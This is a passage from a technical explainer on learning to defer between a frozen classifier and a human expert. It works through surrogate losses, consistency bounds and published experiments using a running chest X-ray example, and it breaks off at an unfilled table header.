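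Without a fee, an image that only the classifier got wrong raises the score, and one that only the radiologist got wrong lowers it. An image that both got right has no effect, and one that both got wrong pulls the score towards zero.

In group B of the running example, the classifier errs on 20 per cent of images and the radiologist on 8 per cent, so the average loss is 0.20 φ(v) + 0.08 φ(−v). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + e^(−v)) = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08) = 0.71, or v = 0.92. The score is positive, so group B goes to the radiologist. Lemma 3 of Narasimhan and colleagues states the general result for the best score v\*:

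$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-v^*(x)}} \;=\; \frac{P(h(x)\neq y\mid x)}{P(h(x)\neq y\mid x)+\mathbb{E}[c(x,y,m)\mid x]}.$$

The right-hand side exceeds one half exactly when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the expected deferral cost, so deferring above one half is optimal for a fixed classifier. The value is 0.33 in group A and 0.47 in group C, so the classifier handles both groups. A fee of 0.05 lowers group B's value to 0.20/0.33 = 0.61, and a fee of 0.12 lowers it to one half, where deferring no longer helps.

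The lemma holds for any frozen classifier, however poor. The earlier classifier labels images "no pneumonia" when 70 per cent of those patients have pneumonia, and the radiologist errs on 40 per cent of the same images. Because the rejector is trained on the classifier's recorded mistakes, the optimum is 0.70/1.10 = 0.64 and these images go to the radiologist. An overconfident classifier therefore does not distort the rejector's decisions in the way it distorts a rule that compares the classifier's confidence with the radiologist's error rate.

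The 0.71 is the classifier's share of the two error rates added together, not the probability that the radiologist is right. If the classifier erred on 2 per cent of some group and the radiologist on 0.8 per cent, the value would also be 0.71, but a hundred readings would prevent about one error there, compared with twelve in group B. A hospital with limited readings should therefore include the fee in the loss and retrain the rejector for each fee it wants to consider, rather than train without a fee and defer the images with the highest scores. Threshold correction does not require this retraining.

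### How the classifier's shortcomings carry over

Lemma 3 describes the best score at each image, which a rejector trained on a finite sample will miss to some extent. Theorem 4 of Narasimhan and colleagues bounds the consequences. Write R(h, v) for the average rejector loss and let ĥ and v̂ be the classifier and rejector that the hospital ends up with. Compared with the best possible classifier and rejector, their excess deferral loss is at most

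$$\Psi\Big(R(\hat h,\hat v)-\min_{v}R(\hat h,v)\Big)\;+\;\Big(P(\hat h(x)\neq y)-\min_{h}P(h(x)\neq y)\Big),$$

where Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. The first part measures how far the rejector is from the best one for this classifier. The second is the classifier's own excess error, and no rejector can reduce it.

The second part is often pessimistic because it counts the classifier's extra errors on every image, including those that go to the radiologist. Suppose the best possible classifier would make 20, 30 and 70 errors in groups A, B and C, and the hospital's makes 25, 60 and 80. The hospital's classifier makes 45 more errors in total, so with a perfect rejector the theorem's bound is 45 extra errors per thousand images. But 30 of those 45 are in group B, which the radiologist reads under either classifier. The best system would make 114 errors and the hospital's makes 129,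 which is only 15 more.

The theorem also requires the deferral cost to be above some positive minimum on every image. A fee guarantees this, but the radiologist's error alone does not, so the theorem excludes the simplest case, where there is no fee. In the proof, the function Ψ first divides the rejector's excess loss by that minimum. A fee of 0.05 therefore multiplies the excess loss by 20, and the bound becomes useless as the fee approaches zero. Lemma 3 doesn't have this restriction, so the right rule is still the method's target when there is no fee. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) later gave similar two-stage losses with guarantees that take the hypothesis class into account.

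### Learning from disagreements

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one expert and no fee, the problem reduces to ordinary classification, so the hospital does not need a special loss. The rejector's decisions matter only on images where exactly one of the model and the radiologist is right, so the hospital can drop the others. On the remaining images, the loss is 1 if the rejector picks the wrong one and 0 if it picks the right one, so the average loss is the error rate of a classifier that predicts whether the radiologist was right. The hospital can train this classifier with any standard method, including methods such as random forests that do not use gradient descent.

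Suppose that the classifier and the radiologist are both wrong on 60 of the thousand X-rays, divided among the groups as follows.

| Group | Both right | Only classifier wrong | Only radiologist wrong | Both wrong | Radiologist right, where exactly one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 31% |
| B | 226 | 50 | 14 | 10 | 78% |
| C | 75 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 44% |
| All | 731 | 105 | 104 | 60 | 50% |

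Only 209 of the thousand images help determine who should answer. A rejector trained on them would learn to defer group B, where the radiologist is right in 50 of 64 disagreements, and to leave the other two groups to the model. The decision for group C is much less certain. If the radiologist's true rate of being right in that group's disagreements is 44 per cent, a sample of 80 would still show the radiologist right in most of them about one time in ten, and deferring the group would then add ten errors per thousand images.

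In a task with two labels, whenever the classifier and the radiologist disagree, exactly one of them is right. The hospital can therefore find the 209 images before it knows any true labels, and it needs to establish true labels only for those. The radiologist still has to read all thousand. With three or more possible labels, the classifier and the radiologist can disagree and both be wrong, so disagreement alone no longer identifies the useful images.

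Clivio and colleagues applied the method to about a hundred pairs of variables, such as the age and height of abalone shells. The task was to decide which variable in each pair causes the other. A statistical method served as the classifier. The experts were either simulated, with strengths in some subject areas and weaknesses in others, or language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024) that read a description of the data. Half of the pairs were for training, but dropping the uninformative ones left only 11 to 36.

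This was enough when the expert's strengths followed a clear pattern. One statistical method was right on 65 per cent of the test pairs and a simulated expert on 54 per cent, while the learned rule reached 87 per cent. Deferring at random, at a rate based on how often the expert was right when the two disagreed, gave 59 per cent. The gains were smaller with the language models. GPT-4o was right on 75 per cent of the pairs, and combining it with each of the three statistical methods gave 75, 77 and 80 per cent. The test set contained only about fifty pairs, so one pair accounts for about two percentage points. Clivio and colleagues note that language models are known to have memorised these pairs, which are available online.

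If each reading carries a fee of 0.05, the discarded images matter again, because deferring any of them loses 0.05. Deferring an image that only the classifier got wrong saves 0.95, and deferring one that only the radiologist got wrong loses 1.05. In group B, the savings come to 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 and the losses to 14 × 1.05 + 236 × 0.05 = 26.5, so deferral is still worthwhile. The task is still a yes-or-no classification, but it now needs all thousand images and a weight for each.

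### Why the rejector needs images the classifier has not seen

All of these methods rely on a record of the classifier's mistakes. That record is misleading if it comes from the images used to train the classifier. A large network can memorise those images and make almost no mistakes on them, in which case the rejector learns never to defer.

Suppose the hospital reuses a thousand X-rays from the classifier's training, in the same mix of groups as before. On the 300 images in group B, the classifier makes 3 errors and the radiologist 24. The optimum in Lemma 3 is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.08) = 0.11, so the rejector leaves the whole group to the classifier. On new patients, the classifier errs on 20 per cent of such images, so the optimum is 0.71 and the rejector should defer them to the radiologist. The hospital would make 165 errors per thousand new patients instead of 129. Adding more images from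 the same training set would only reinforce the rejector's mistake.

The remedy is to train the rejector on labelled images that were not used to train the classifier. Jitkrittum and colleagues do this in their experiments. Soen and colleagues do too, splitting each dataset into one part for the classifier and the expert model, one for the rejector and one for testing. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for the rejector. Separate images matter even more when the expert is also a model trained on the same data, because two networks that have both memorised a training set rarely disagree on it.

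A radiologist has not memorised the classifier's training images, so readings of those images still give a fair estimate of the radiologist's error rate. Threshold correction can use these readings, but a rejector trained on disagreements cannot. Estimating the classifier's and the radiologist's error rates separately is therefore useful when readings of new images are scarce.

A more detailed target than a record of mistakes might get some use out of the training images too. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) predicts a network's failures by learning the probability that the network gives to the true label, using the network's own training set. An image that the classifier gets right with a probability of 0.6 then counts as harder than one it gets right with 0.99, whereas a record of mistakes treats them alike. But if the network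 has memorised its training set thoroughly, nearly all of these probabilities are close to one, and the target is little help in predicting failures on new images.

### Why a fee causes trouble in a joint loss

Narasimhan and colleagues turned to post-hoc methods because of a problem with fees in joint training. When they add a fee c₀ to the joint loss of Mozannar and Sontag, an extra term appears that rewards the network for giving some probability to every label, right or wrong. This is a form of label smoothing, a technique that developers sometimes use in small doses to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Here the dose depends on the fee and on the number of labels L. On an image that the expert gets wrong, the optimal output for a label with true probability P is

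$$\frac{P+c_0}{1+L\,c_0}.$$

For a fee of 0.05 and an image whose label is certain, a network with 10 labels should give 0.70 to the true label and 0.03 to each of the others. With 100 labels, it should give 0.175 to the true label and 0.008 to each of the others. The true label still ranks first, so the loss is still Bayes-consistent, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily confuse labels when the gap is that small.

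This explains the poor fit to the training data mentioned earlier. The decline in accuracy was clear on CIFAR-100 and milder on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Verma and Nalisnick's one-versus-all loss had the same problem. Mozannar and Sontag's original loss differs slightly from the version in this analysis. It avoids the smoothing on images that the expert gets right, but not on the others.

Keeping the fee out of the classifier's training solves the underfitting, but it is no longer the only solution. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) confirms the cause and reports that Liu and colleagues have since found a joint loss without the smoothing term. The underfitting is therefore a reason to avoid particular joint losses, but a weaker argument against joint training in general.

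### How the two post-hoc methods performed

In their main experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues did not start from an ordinary classifier. They first trained the network with the joint loss and no fee, where the smoothing does not arise, then froze it and trained a rejector for each fee. The frozen network therefore already had an output for "defer" that reflected the expert's record, and the rejector only had to correct it. Its score was

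$$v(x) \;=\; g(x) \;+\; \frac{p_{\text{defer}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{defer}}(x)} \;-\; \frac{\max_y p_y(x)}{1-p_{\text{defer}}(x)},$$

where only g(x) was new. In the earlier example of an image with an 80 per cent probability of pneumonia and a radiologist who is right 92 per cent of the time, the frozen outputs were 0.42 for pneumonia and 0.48 for "defer". The two fractions recover 0.92 and 0.80, so the score is g(x) + 0.12. If the frozen outputs were always this accurate, g(x) could simply be minus the fee. In practice g(x) also has to make up for the network's errors.

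The first test used artificial points in a plane, split into two equally common groups. A straight line could separate the labels in one group, but in the other the labels formed two concentric circles. The classifier was linear. The expert was nonlinear but had been trained only on the circles. Across 250 trials with deferral penalties from 0 to 0.5, the trained rejector matched or beat both joint losses at most deferral rates. It also beat threshold correction, because a linear model cannot estimate the label probabilities well when the labels form circles. Chow's rule did much worse than threshold correction when many points went to the expert.

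In tests on real images, Narasimhan and colleagues trained specialist experts on half the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on the dogs in ImageNet, and a smaller classifier on all classes. Both post-hoc methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates. This time threshold correction did slightly better than the trained rejector, probably because neural networks estimated both probabilities well enough to compare them directly. Together, the experiments favour threshold correction when the classifier is flexible enough to give good probabilities, and a trained rejector when it is not.

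The advantage over joint training was largest when the fee was high and few images went to the expert. In that range, the joint losses did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. This comparison reflects the smoothing problem more than a general weakness of joint training. The newer joint loss was not available for the test.

In another set of experiments, the expert was a larger model trained on every class, and the aim was to save computation. Both post-hoc methods again clearly beat the joint losses, but they only roughly matched or slightly beat Chow's rule, as expected when the expert is accurate on nearly everything.

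The most relevant comparison for a hospital with an existing classifier is a smaller one in the supplementary material. The first stage was an ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy and without information about the expert, and the rejector was a linear function of its internal representation. For most fees on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this did worse than methods whose first stage was trained using the expert's record. A representation trained only to predict labels may lack the information a linear rejector needs to recognise where the expert tends to be wrong. A larger rejector with access to the image might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

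Narasimhan and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it depends on a reliable first-stage classifier. The classifier's errors carry over to the final system, and second-stage errors can add to them. All of their experts were neural networks or simple classifiers, so the results do not show how well a rejector can learn a radiologist's mistakes.

### Density-ratio losses

The method of Soen and colleagues also trains only a rejector, but derives its loss differently. It gives each training image two weights, one for the classifier and one for the expert. The classifier's weights describe the mix of images that would suit it best, and the expert's weights do the same for the expert.

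To find the classifier's preferred mix, the method gives more weight to images with a low expected loss, subject to a penalty for moving away from the real mix. The penalty is a positive number γ, called the temperature, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution weights each image in proportion to

$$w(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\text{expected loss on }x}{\gamma}\Big).$$

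A low temperature concentrates the weight on the images the classifier handles best, and a high temperature leaves the mix of images almost unchanged. The expert's weighting has the same form, and the density ratio is the classifier's weight divided by the expert's.

Taking the logarithm of this ratio recovers the optimal rule for a fixed classifier, which Soen and colleagues call Chow's rule. With equal temperatures, the logarithm is the expert's expected loss minus the classifier's, divided by γ. Deferring when the ratio is at most e^(−c₀/γ) is therefore the same as deferring when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. In group B with γ = 0.5, the weights are 0.67 for the classifier and 0.85 for the radiologist, a ratio of 0.79. A fee of 0.05 sets the cut-off at 0.90, so the rule defers group B to the radiologist. Groups A and C both have a ratio of 1.11,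 so they stay with the classifier.

This first variant, which Soen and colleagues call marginal, is hard to use because it requires the expected loss on each image. A training set usually has only one label per image, which reveals the loss on that occasion and not its average. The second variant, called joint, reweights pairs of images and labels instead. ("Joint" refers here to the distribution of images and labels. The classifier is still frozen.) It replaces the exponential of the average loss with the average of the exponential, which a sample can estimate without bias. Write ℓ_h and ℓ_m for the losses of the classifier and the expert on a training image, and u(x) for the score. With a squared penalty, the rejector then minimises

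$$e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\,\big(u(x)-1\big)^2 \;+\; e^{-\ell_m/\gamma}\,\big(u(x)+1\big)^2.$$

The classifier's performance on each image determines how strongly that image pulls the score towards +1, and the expert's performance determines how strongly it pulls the score towards −1. The system defers when the score is below a threshold, which the hospital can set on held-out images to match its workload.

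In the joint variant, the ratio is instead an average of e^(−(ℓ_h − ℓ_m)/γ) over the possible labels of an image, with extra weight on the labels that the expert tends to get right. Because the exponential is convex, this average is never smaller than the exponential of the average exponent. So whenever the joint variant defers an image, the optimal rule would also defer it if the labels followed this reweighted distribution. Soen and colleagues consider the reweighting useful in practice because it emphasises the uncertainty that the expert can resolve. However, it also prevents the method from minimising the original deferral loss in general, and their general guarantee includes a gap that more data does not remove.

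The gap disappears if the loss only counts errors and the classifier's and expert's temperatures have the right values for the fee. With a fee of 0.05 and a classifier temperature of 0.5, the expert's temperature has to be about 0.43. With no fee, the two temperatures can be equal.

At a very low temperature, an image counts fully for each side, classifier or expert, that got it right and not at all for a side that got it wrong. The best score is then the classifier's accuracy minus the expert's, divided by their sum. The numerator is the negative of what Diff-01 estimates. Dividing by the sum makes no difference when the threshold is zero, but it changes the order of cases when the expert can read only some of them. An expert advantage of 12 points gives a score of −0.07 if the accuracies are 80 and 92 per cent, and −0.17 if they are 30 and 42 per cent. The second case goes to the expert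 first, although an expert reading would prevent equally many errors in both. When trained without a fee, the rejector loss of Narasimhan and colleagues instead favours cases on which both sides are accurate, because it compares error rates.

With one pair of networks and a quarter of cases deferred, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was between 65.1 and 65.4 per cent for a plain confidence cut-off, Diff-01 and both versions of the density-ratio method. On the tissue images with a specialist expert, the better version of the density-ratio method reached 87.1 per cent at the same deferral rate, while Diff-01 reached 84.9, barely above the 84.6 from deferring at random. MaxProb, which predicts the expert's confidence, also reached 87.1 on the tissue images but did considerably worse than the density-ratio method on most of the other corrupted datasets.

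The error bars in these results understate the uncertainty because Soen and colleagues retrained the rejector eleven times with the same classifier and expert, so the bars don't show how much the results would vary with other networks. They also trained the rejector on clean labels, even where the classifier and expert had been trained on noisy ones. This gave every learned rule an advantage over the confidence cut-off that it would not have in a hospital with noisy records.

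Human experts also pose a difficulty because both versions in the main experiments use the expert's predicted probabilities. If a radiologist supplies only a label, the hospital can use only the version that counts errors, which is also the one with the exact guarantee. Soen and colleagues tested that version on ImageNet with the dog specialist. When the specialist had seen few non-dog pictures, it was less accurate at nearly every deferral rate than the main experiments' version with equal temperatures and predicted probabilities.

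## Two-stage surrogate losses and what is proved about them

The rejector loss of Narasimhan and colleagues weights each image by the mistakes that the classifier and the radiologist make on it. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, weight each image by correct answers instead, and let the rejector choose among several experts. They had in mind classifiers such as large language models, which can take weeks or months to retrain. Their guarantees account for the hypothesis class, but some need conditions that a hospital with human experts will rarely meet.

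### A loss over "keep" and every expert

With one expert, the second-stage loss on a training image is

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\;\phi\big(-v(x)\big)\;+\;\big(1-c(x,y,m)\big)\;\phi\big(v(x)\big), \qquad \phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

As before, v(x) is the rejector's score and a positive score means "defer". (Mao and colleagues use the opposite sign.) A correct answer from the frozen classifier pushes the score down, and a correct answer from the radiologist pushes it up. The best score v\* satisfies

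$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-v^*(x)}}=\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[c\mid x]}{P(h(x)=y\mid x)+1-\mathbb{E}[c\mid x]}.$$

In group B of the running example, the classifier is right on 80 per cent of images and the radiologist on 92 per cent, so the value is 0.92/(0.80 + 0.92) = 0.53 and the group goes to the radiologist. The values for groups A and C are 0.49 and 0.48, so the classifier keeps both, and all three decisions are optimal.

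With J experts, the rejector gives a score to "keep" and to each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into shares p₀, p₁, …, p_J that sum to one. The largest share wins. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\,\log p_0(x)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\log p_j(x),$$

where c_j is the cost of deferring to expert j. At the optimum, each share is proportional to the average weight of its option. If a second radiologist is right on 88 per cent of group B, the shares are 0.31 for the classifier, 0.35 for the first radiologist and 0.34 for the second.

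The theory assumes that every cost lies between 0 and 1. Adding a fee of 0.05 to the radiologist's error breaks this assumption, because a wrong reading then has a cost of 1.05 and a weight of −0.05. On an image that both the classifier and the radiologist get wrong, the rejector could lower the loss without limit by making the score ever more negative. Adding 0.05 to both weights fixes this. The better option stays the same because both averages rise equally. In group B, the average weights become 0.85 for the classifier and 0.92 for the radiologist.

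Mao and colleagues give two versions of the loss, which differ in the score for "keep". In the predictor-rejector version, the rejector is a separate function and "keep" always scores zero. In the score-based version, "keep" takes the classifier's highest raw label score, the number that goes into the softmax. Both versions have the same optimal decisions, but the score-based one can be harder to learn, because adding 5 to every raw score changes the highest score without changing any probability. In group B, the radiologist's score should exceed the score for "keep" by 0.14. If the classifier's highest raw score is 3 on one image and 8 on another, the score-based rejector has to output 3.14 and 8.14. In the predictor-rejector version, it outputs 0.14 for both. The predictor-rejector version also works with a purchased classifier that outputs only a label.

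When the experts are models ordered from cheap to expensive, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest training a separate deferral function for each and using the first model whose function does not defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats all the decision-makers as fixed experts and trains only the router. Its loss gives cheaper experts larger weights, and the paper proves Bayes-consistency for task losses more general than classification error.

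### Weighting by correct answers or by errors

For one expert and no fee, the accuracy-weighted loss of Mao and colleagues and the error-weighted loss of Narasimhan and colleagues differ only on images where the choice does not matter:

| Who is right | Error-weighted loss | Accuracy-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier | φ(−v) | φ(−v) |
| Only the radiologist | φ(v) | φ(v) |
| Both | 0 | φ(v) + φ(−v) |
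| Neither | φ(v) + φ(−v) | 0 |

The sum φ(v) + φ(−v) is smallest at v = 0, so it pulls the score towards 0, where the rule is undecided. This pull comes from images that both sides get wrong if the loss uses error weights, and from images that both get right if it uses accuracy weights. Images that both get right are usually far more common. In the running example there are 731 of them, compared with 60 that both get wrong.

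Group B has 50 images that only the radiologist gets right, 14 that only the classifier gets right, 226 that both get right and 10 that neither does. The optimal "defer" share is 276/516 = 0.53 with accuracy weights and 60/84 = 0.71 with error weights. Dropping the uninformative images, those that both or neither get right, as Clivio and colleagues do, gives 50/64 = 0.78. All three shares lead to the same decision, by different margins.

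A small margin does no harm if the rejector can fit each group separately. Both losses then depend on the same comparison of counts, so they lead to the same decisions even on a small sample. The margin matters when a single network cannot fit all the images well. Suppose a rejector has to give every image the same score. Under either loss, the best such rejector defers everything and makes 164 errors per thousand images, compared with 129 if it could tell the groups apart. Its average loss is only 0.0018 above the minimum with accuracy weights, compared with 0.0125 with error weights, so a network trained with accuracy weights can reduce its loss very little by learning to tell the groups apart.

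When a task is so hard that the classifier and the expert are both usually wrong, the advantage reverses, because the accuracy-weighted loss then gives no weight to most of the uninformative images.

Adding experts strengthens the pull towards indecision. Montreuil and colleagues show that in joint losses of this type, the gradient grows with the number of correct options, and the same algebra applies to the second-stage loss. An image that the classifier and three experts all get right has a total weight of four, while an image that only one expert gets right has a weight of one. The easiest images therefore influence training the most, and they pull all the shares towards equality.

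The alternative loss of Montreuil and colleagues avoids this competition by using separate outputs. A correct prediction raises that expert's estimated accuracy without lowering any other expert's. The constant in their guarantee does not grow with the number of experts, provided each expert's term keeps a fixed weight. However, the final decision compares these accuracy estimates with the classifier's label probabilities, so an overconfident frozen classifier distorts the decision just as it distorts threshold correction.

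### What an H-consistency bound guarantees

Unlike Bayes-consistency, an H-consistency bound applies to a particular hypothesis class H and to a surrogate loss that is low but not yet minimal. Let Δ be the amount by which a function's average loss exceeds the lowest in the class. The bound has the form

$$\Delta_{\text{deferral}}+M_{\text{deferral}}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}+M_{\text{surrogate}}\big),$$

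where Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0.

The term M is the minimizability gap, which is the loss of the best single function in the class minus the loss one could reach by picking a different function from the class for every image. In the earlier example of rejectors that give all images the same score, the best one makes 164 errors per thousand, but choosing one separately for each group would give 129, so the gap in the deferral loss is 0.035. More data cannot reduce the gap. It is zero if the class contains all functions, or if its best member is as good as the best function overall.

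The approximation error is a more familiar measure of how limiting the class affects the loss. It is the difference between the best loss in the class and the best loss over all functions. Mao's thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, which includes the 2023 results, points out that the minimizability gap is never larger than the approximation error and can be smaller, so bounds that use the gap can be tighter.

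### The bound for logistic loss in both stages

Suppose the classifier was trained with cross-entropy, the rejector uses the logistic loss above, and both minimizability gaps are zero. Let ε₁ be the classifier's excess cross-entropy and ε₂ the rejector's excess loss. Let a_j and b_j be the smallest and largest values that 1 − c_j can take. Mao and colleagues prove that the excess deferral loss is at most

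$$\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_1}\;+\;\sqrt{2}\,\Big(1+\sum_j b_j\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sum_j a_j}}.$$

Suppose a hospital sets the cost of a reading at 0.05 if the radiologist is right and 0.90 if the radiologist is wrong, so that a = 0.10 and b = 0.95. If both excess losses are 0.01, the bound is 0.14 + 0.87 = 1.01, which guarantees nothing because the deferral loss cannot exceed 1. For the bound to fall to 0.05, with each term contributing half, ε₁ would have to be about 0.0003 and ε₂ about 0.000008.

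If the cost is just the radiologist's error, 1 − c is zero on every image the radiologist gets wrong. The formula then divides by a = 0, so the bound is infinite. Theorem 4 of Narasimhan and colleagues fails in the opposite case, when the cost can be zero.

The division is avoidable. An earlier line in the proof of Mao and colleagues, applied to the logistic loss, bounds the second part by

$$\sqrt{2\,\Big(1+\sum_j b_j\Big)\,\varepsilon_2}.$$

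In the example, this is 0.20 instead of 0.87, and it stays finite when the cost is the radiologist's error. It can also be fairly informative. The rejector that gives every image the same score has ε₂ = 0.0018, so its excess deferral loss is bounded by 0.085, compared with a true excess of 0.035.

The classifier's term can also be far too pessimistic, because cross-entropy penalises overconfidence while the deferral loss depends only on the classifier's label. Recalibrating the overconfident classifier from the earlier table would lower its cross-entropy by about 0.10 without changing any label, so the term is about 0.45 even if no better labels are possible. In the proof, this term replaces the classifier's excess error rate, which would be zero in that case. A hospital that can estimate the excess error rate directly should use that estimate instead.

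The square roots come from the logistic loss. The mean absolute error loss, which replaces −log p with 1 − p, has a linear bound, so with one expert the rejector's part of the excess deferral loss is at most 2ε₂. But this loss is harder to minimise. Montreuil and colleagues show that it can have negative curvature, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the correct option has a very small share.

Freezing the classifier keeps the factor in the linear bound small, because the rejector chooses among a few decision-makers rather than among labels. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves a linear bound for a joint loss, where the factor is the number of labels plus the number of experts, or 101 for a hundred labels and one expert. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) uses a hinge loss to train several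 classifiers together with a router, and the factor in its linear bound is 198 for two classifiers and a hundred labels. These factors multiply different losses, so they can't be used to rank the methods, and the two-stage guarantee still has to add the frozen classifier's own error.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also show that the logistic bound improves when the best two options are rarely close. If the best option always beats the next best by at least some fixed margin, the bound becomes linear in the surrogate's excess loss. In the running example, the smallest difference in error rates is 0.05, so with accuracy weights the tighter square-root bound implies a linear bound of 80ε₂. The linear bound is tighter than the square-root bound only when ε₂ is below about 0.0006.

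### When a perfect rule exists

A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it over a hypothesis class achieves zero deferral loss whenever some member of the class does. Bayes-consistency does not ensure this. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the joint losses of Mozannar and Sontag and of Verma and Nalisnick are Bayes-consistent but can miss such a solution even with linear models.

Mao and colleagues prove realizable consistency for their two-stage losses under two conditions. Multiplying any function in the class by a constant must give another function in the class, as is true of linear functions and many neural networks. Each expert's cost must also be constant, whether or not the expert is right.

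The second condition excludes most cases of interest. If every deferral has a positive cost, the deferral loss can be zero only if the system never defers and the classifier is always right. The theorem then guarantees that training finds a perfect classifier if the class contains one, and that the rejector learns never to defer. It does not cover a radiologist who is right exactly where the classifier is wrong.

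Mao, Mohri and Zhong state that the 2023 result does not extend to costs based on the experts' errors. An invented example shows why. Suppose a single number x describes each image, the rejector's score must have the form ax + b, and there are a thousand images of three kinds. Minimising the predictor-rejector version of the accuracy-weighted loss gives the following scores.

| x | Images | Who is right | Score | Decision |
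|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Only the classifier | −0.11 | keep |
| 1 | 100 | Only the radiologist | −0.10 | keep |
| 10 | 800 | Both | 0.01 | defer |

A rejector with the score x − 0.5, for example, makes no errors, because it keeps the images at 0 and defers the rest. But it gives the 800 easy images a score of 9.5, and the accuracy-weighted loss heavily penalises large scores on images that both the classifier and the expert get right. The minimiser instead keeps their score close to zero, which forces the same decision on the images at 0 and 1. The system then makes 100 avoidable errors, and more data of the same kind would not help.

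The 800 easy images contribute nothing to the error-weighted loss. The loss falls towards zero as the rejector multiplies the score x − 0.5 by a larger and larger number, and the decisions are correct throughout.

For a choice between two fixed decision-makers, Mao, Mohri and Zhong propose the loss

$$c_1\,\Phi(r_2-r_1)\;+\;c_2\,\Phi(r_1-r_2),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two options, c₁ and c₂ are their costs, and Φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. Let option 1 be the frozen classifier and option 2 the radiologist, and write v for r₂ − r₁. With the logistic loss, this is exactly the error-weighted loss that Narasimhan and colleagues published in 2022. The newer theorems therefore supply guarantees for an existing method.

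This surrogate loss is provably realizable-consistent if the hypothesis class allows scaling, Φ falls to zero for large arguments, and Φ is at least 1 for arguments that are zero or negative. The logistic loss meets the last condition if it uses base-2 logarithms, which only rescales it. The surrogate also has an H-consistency bound. The general form of the bound divides by the smallest possible sum of the two costs, which is zero if the classifier and the expert can both be right and there is no fee. As with the 2023 bound, this division by zero can be avoided for the logistic loss.

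### More than two options

Extending the error-weighted loss to more options is harder. The natural approach is to weight each option by the total cost of all the others. This targets the right rule, because the option with the lowest average cost gets the largest average weight. But if only one of three options is correct, it gets weight 2 and each wrong option gets weight 1. Because the wrong options still have positive weight, minimizing the loss can fail to find a perfect rule.

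Mao, Mohri and Zhong correct this by subtracting the number of options minus two from every weight. With three options, the effect depends on how many are right:

| How many are right | Weight on each right option | Weight on each wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | −1 |
| Three | −1 | – |

The loss works as intended when exactly one option is right. When two are right, the weight on the wrong option is −1. With the logistic version, a rejector can then lower the loss without limit by pushing that option's share towards zero. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore assumes that at most one decision-maker, including the frozen classifier, is right on any case. The H-consistency bound needs the same condition when the only costs are errors.

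This condition almost never holds in a hospital. The classifier and the radiologist in the running example are both right on most images, and adding a second radiologist can only increase the overlap. The condition suits specialists who cover separate sets of cases and are useless outside them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong call overlapping experts an important setting for further experiments. The 2023 loss remains Bayes-consistent when experts overlap, so it is the safer choice there, although its guarantee is weaker when a perfect rule exists.

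### The 2023 experiments and the missing baseline

Mao and colleagues tested their loss on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The classifier and the rejector were very small networks (ResNet-4), and the three experts were larger ones with 10, 16 and 28 layers. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system in per cent, averaged over three runs. The base cost is a fixed penalty for each deferral to a given expert, and it is higher for larger experts.

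| Dataset | Base cost | Classifier alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | none | 91.12 | 91.85 | 92.77 | 93.30 |
| SVHN | 0.10–0.14 | 91.12 | 91.66 | 92.05 | 92.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 70.56 | 72.63 | 75.84 | 77.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30–0.34 | 70.56 | 71.73 | 72.31 | 72.42 |

Accuracy rises with every added expert, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from good routing because the paper does not report how accurate each expert is alone. Without a base cost, simply sending every image to the largest network might do better than the learned rule. The paper also does not report how often the system defers, so it is unclear from the results with a base cost how much expert use the extra accuracy requires.

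The experiments also fall outside the conditions of the main bound. Without a base cost, the cost is the expert's error, and the stated bound is infinite. With a base cost added to the error, the cost of a wrong answer exceeds 1.

The table includes no competing method. Mao and colleagues write that they know of no established baseline for two-stage deferral. They argue that the post-hoc approach of Narasimhan and colleagues corrects joint losses, so it does not apply to a classifier already trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

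This describes the main experiments in the 2022 paper reasonably well, but it is wrong about the rejector loss. Narasimhan and colleagues state that the loss gives a calibrated deferral rule for any base classifier, and their supplementary test used a classifier trained with cross-entropy alone. Montreuil and colleagues later list both papers as two-stage methods. The 2022 loss would have been a natural baseline for the one-expert results.

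### Comparing the 2023 and 2025 losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong compare their multi-expert loss with the 2023 loss on four image datasets. They construct three experts, each always right on its own share of the classes and wrong on all others. The first expert covers the first 30 per cent of the classes, the second the next 30 per cent, and the third the remaining 40 per cent. Every image goes to one of the three. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

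| Dataset | 2023 loss | 2025 loss | Gain in points |
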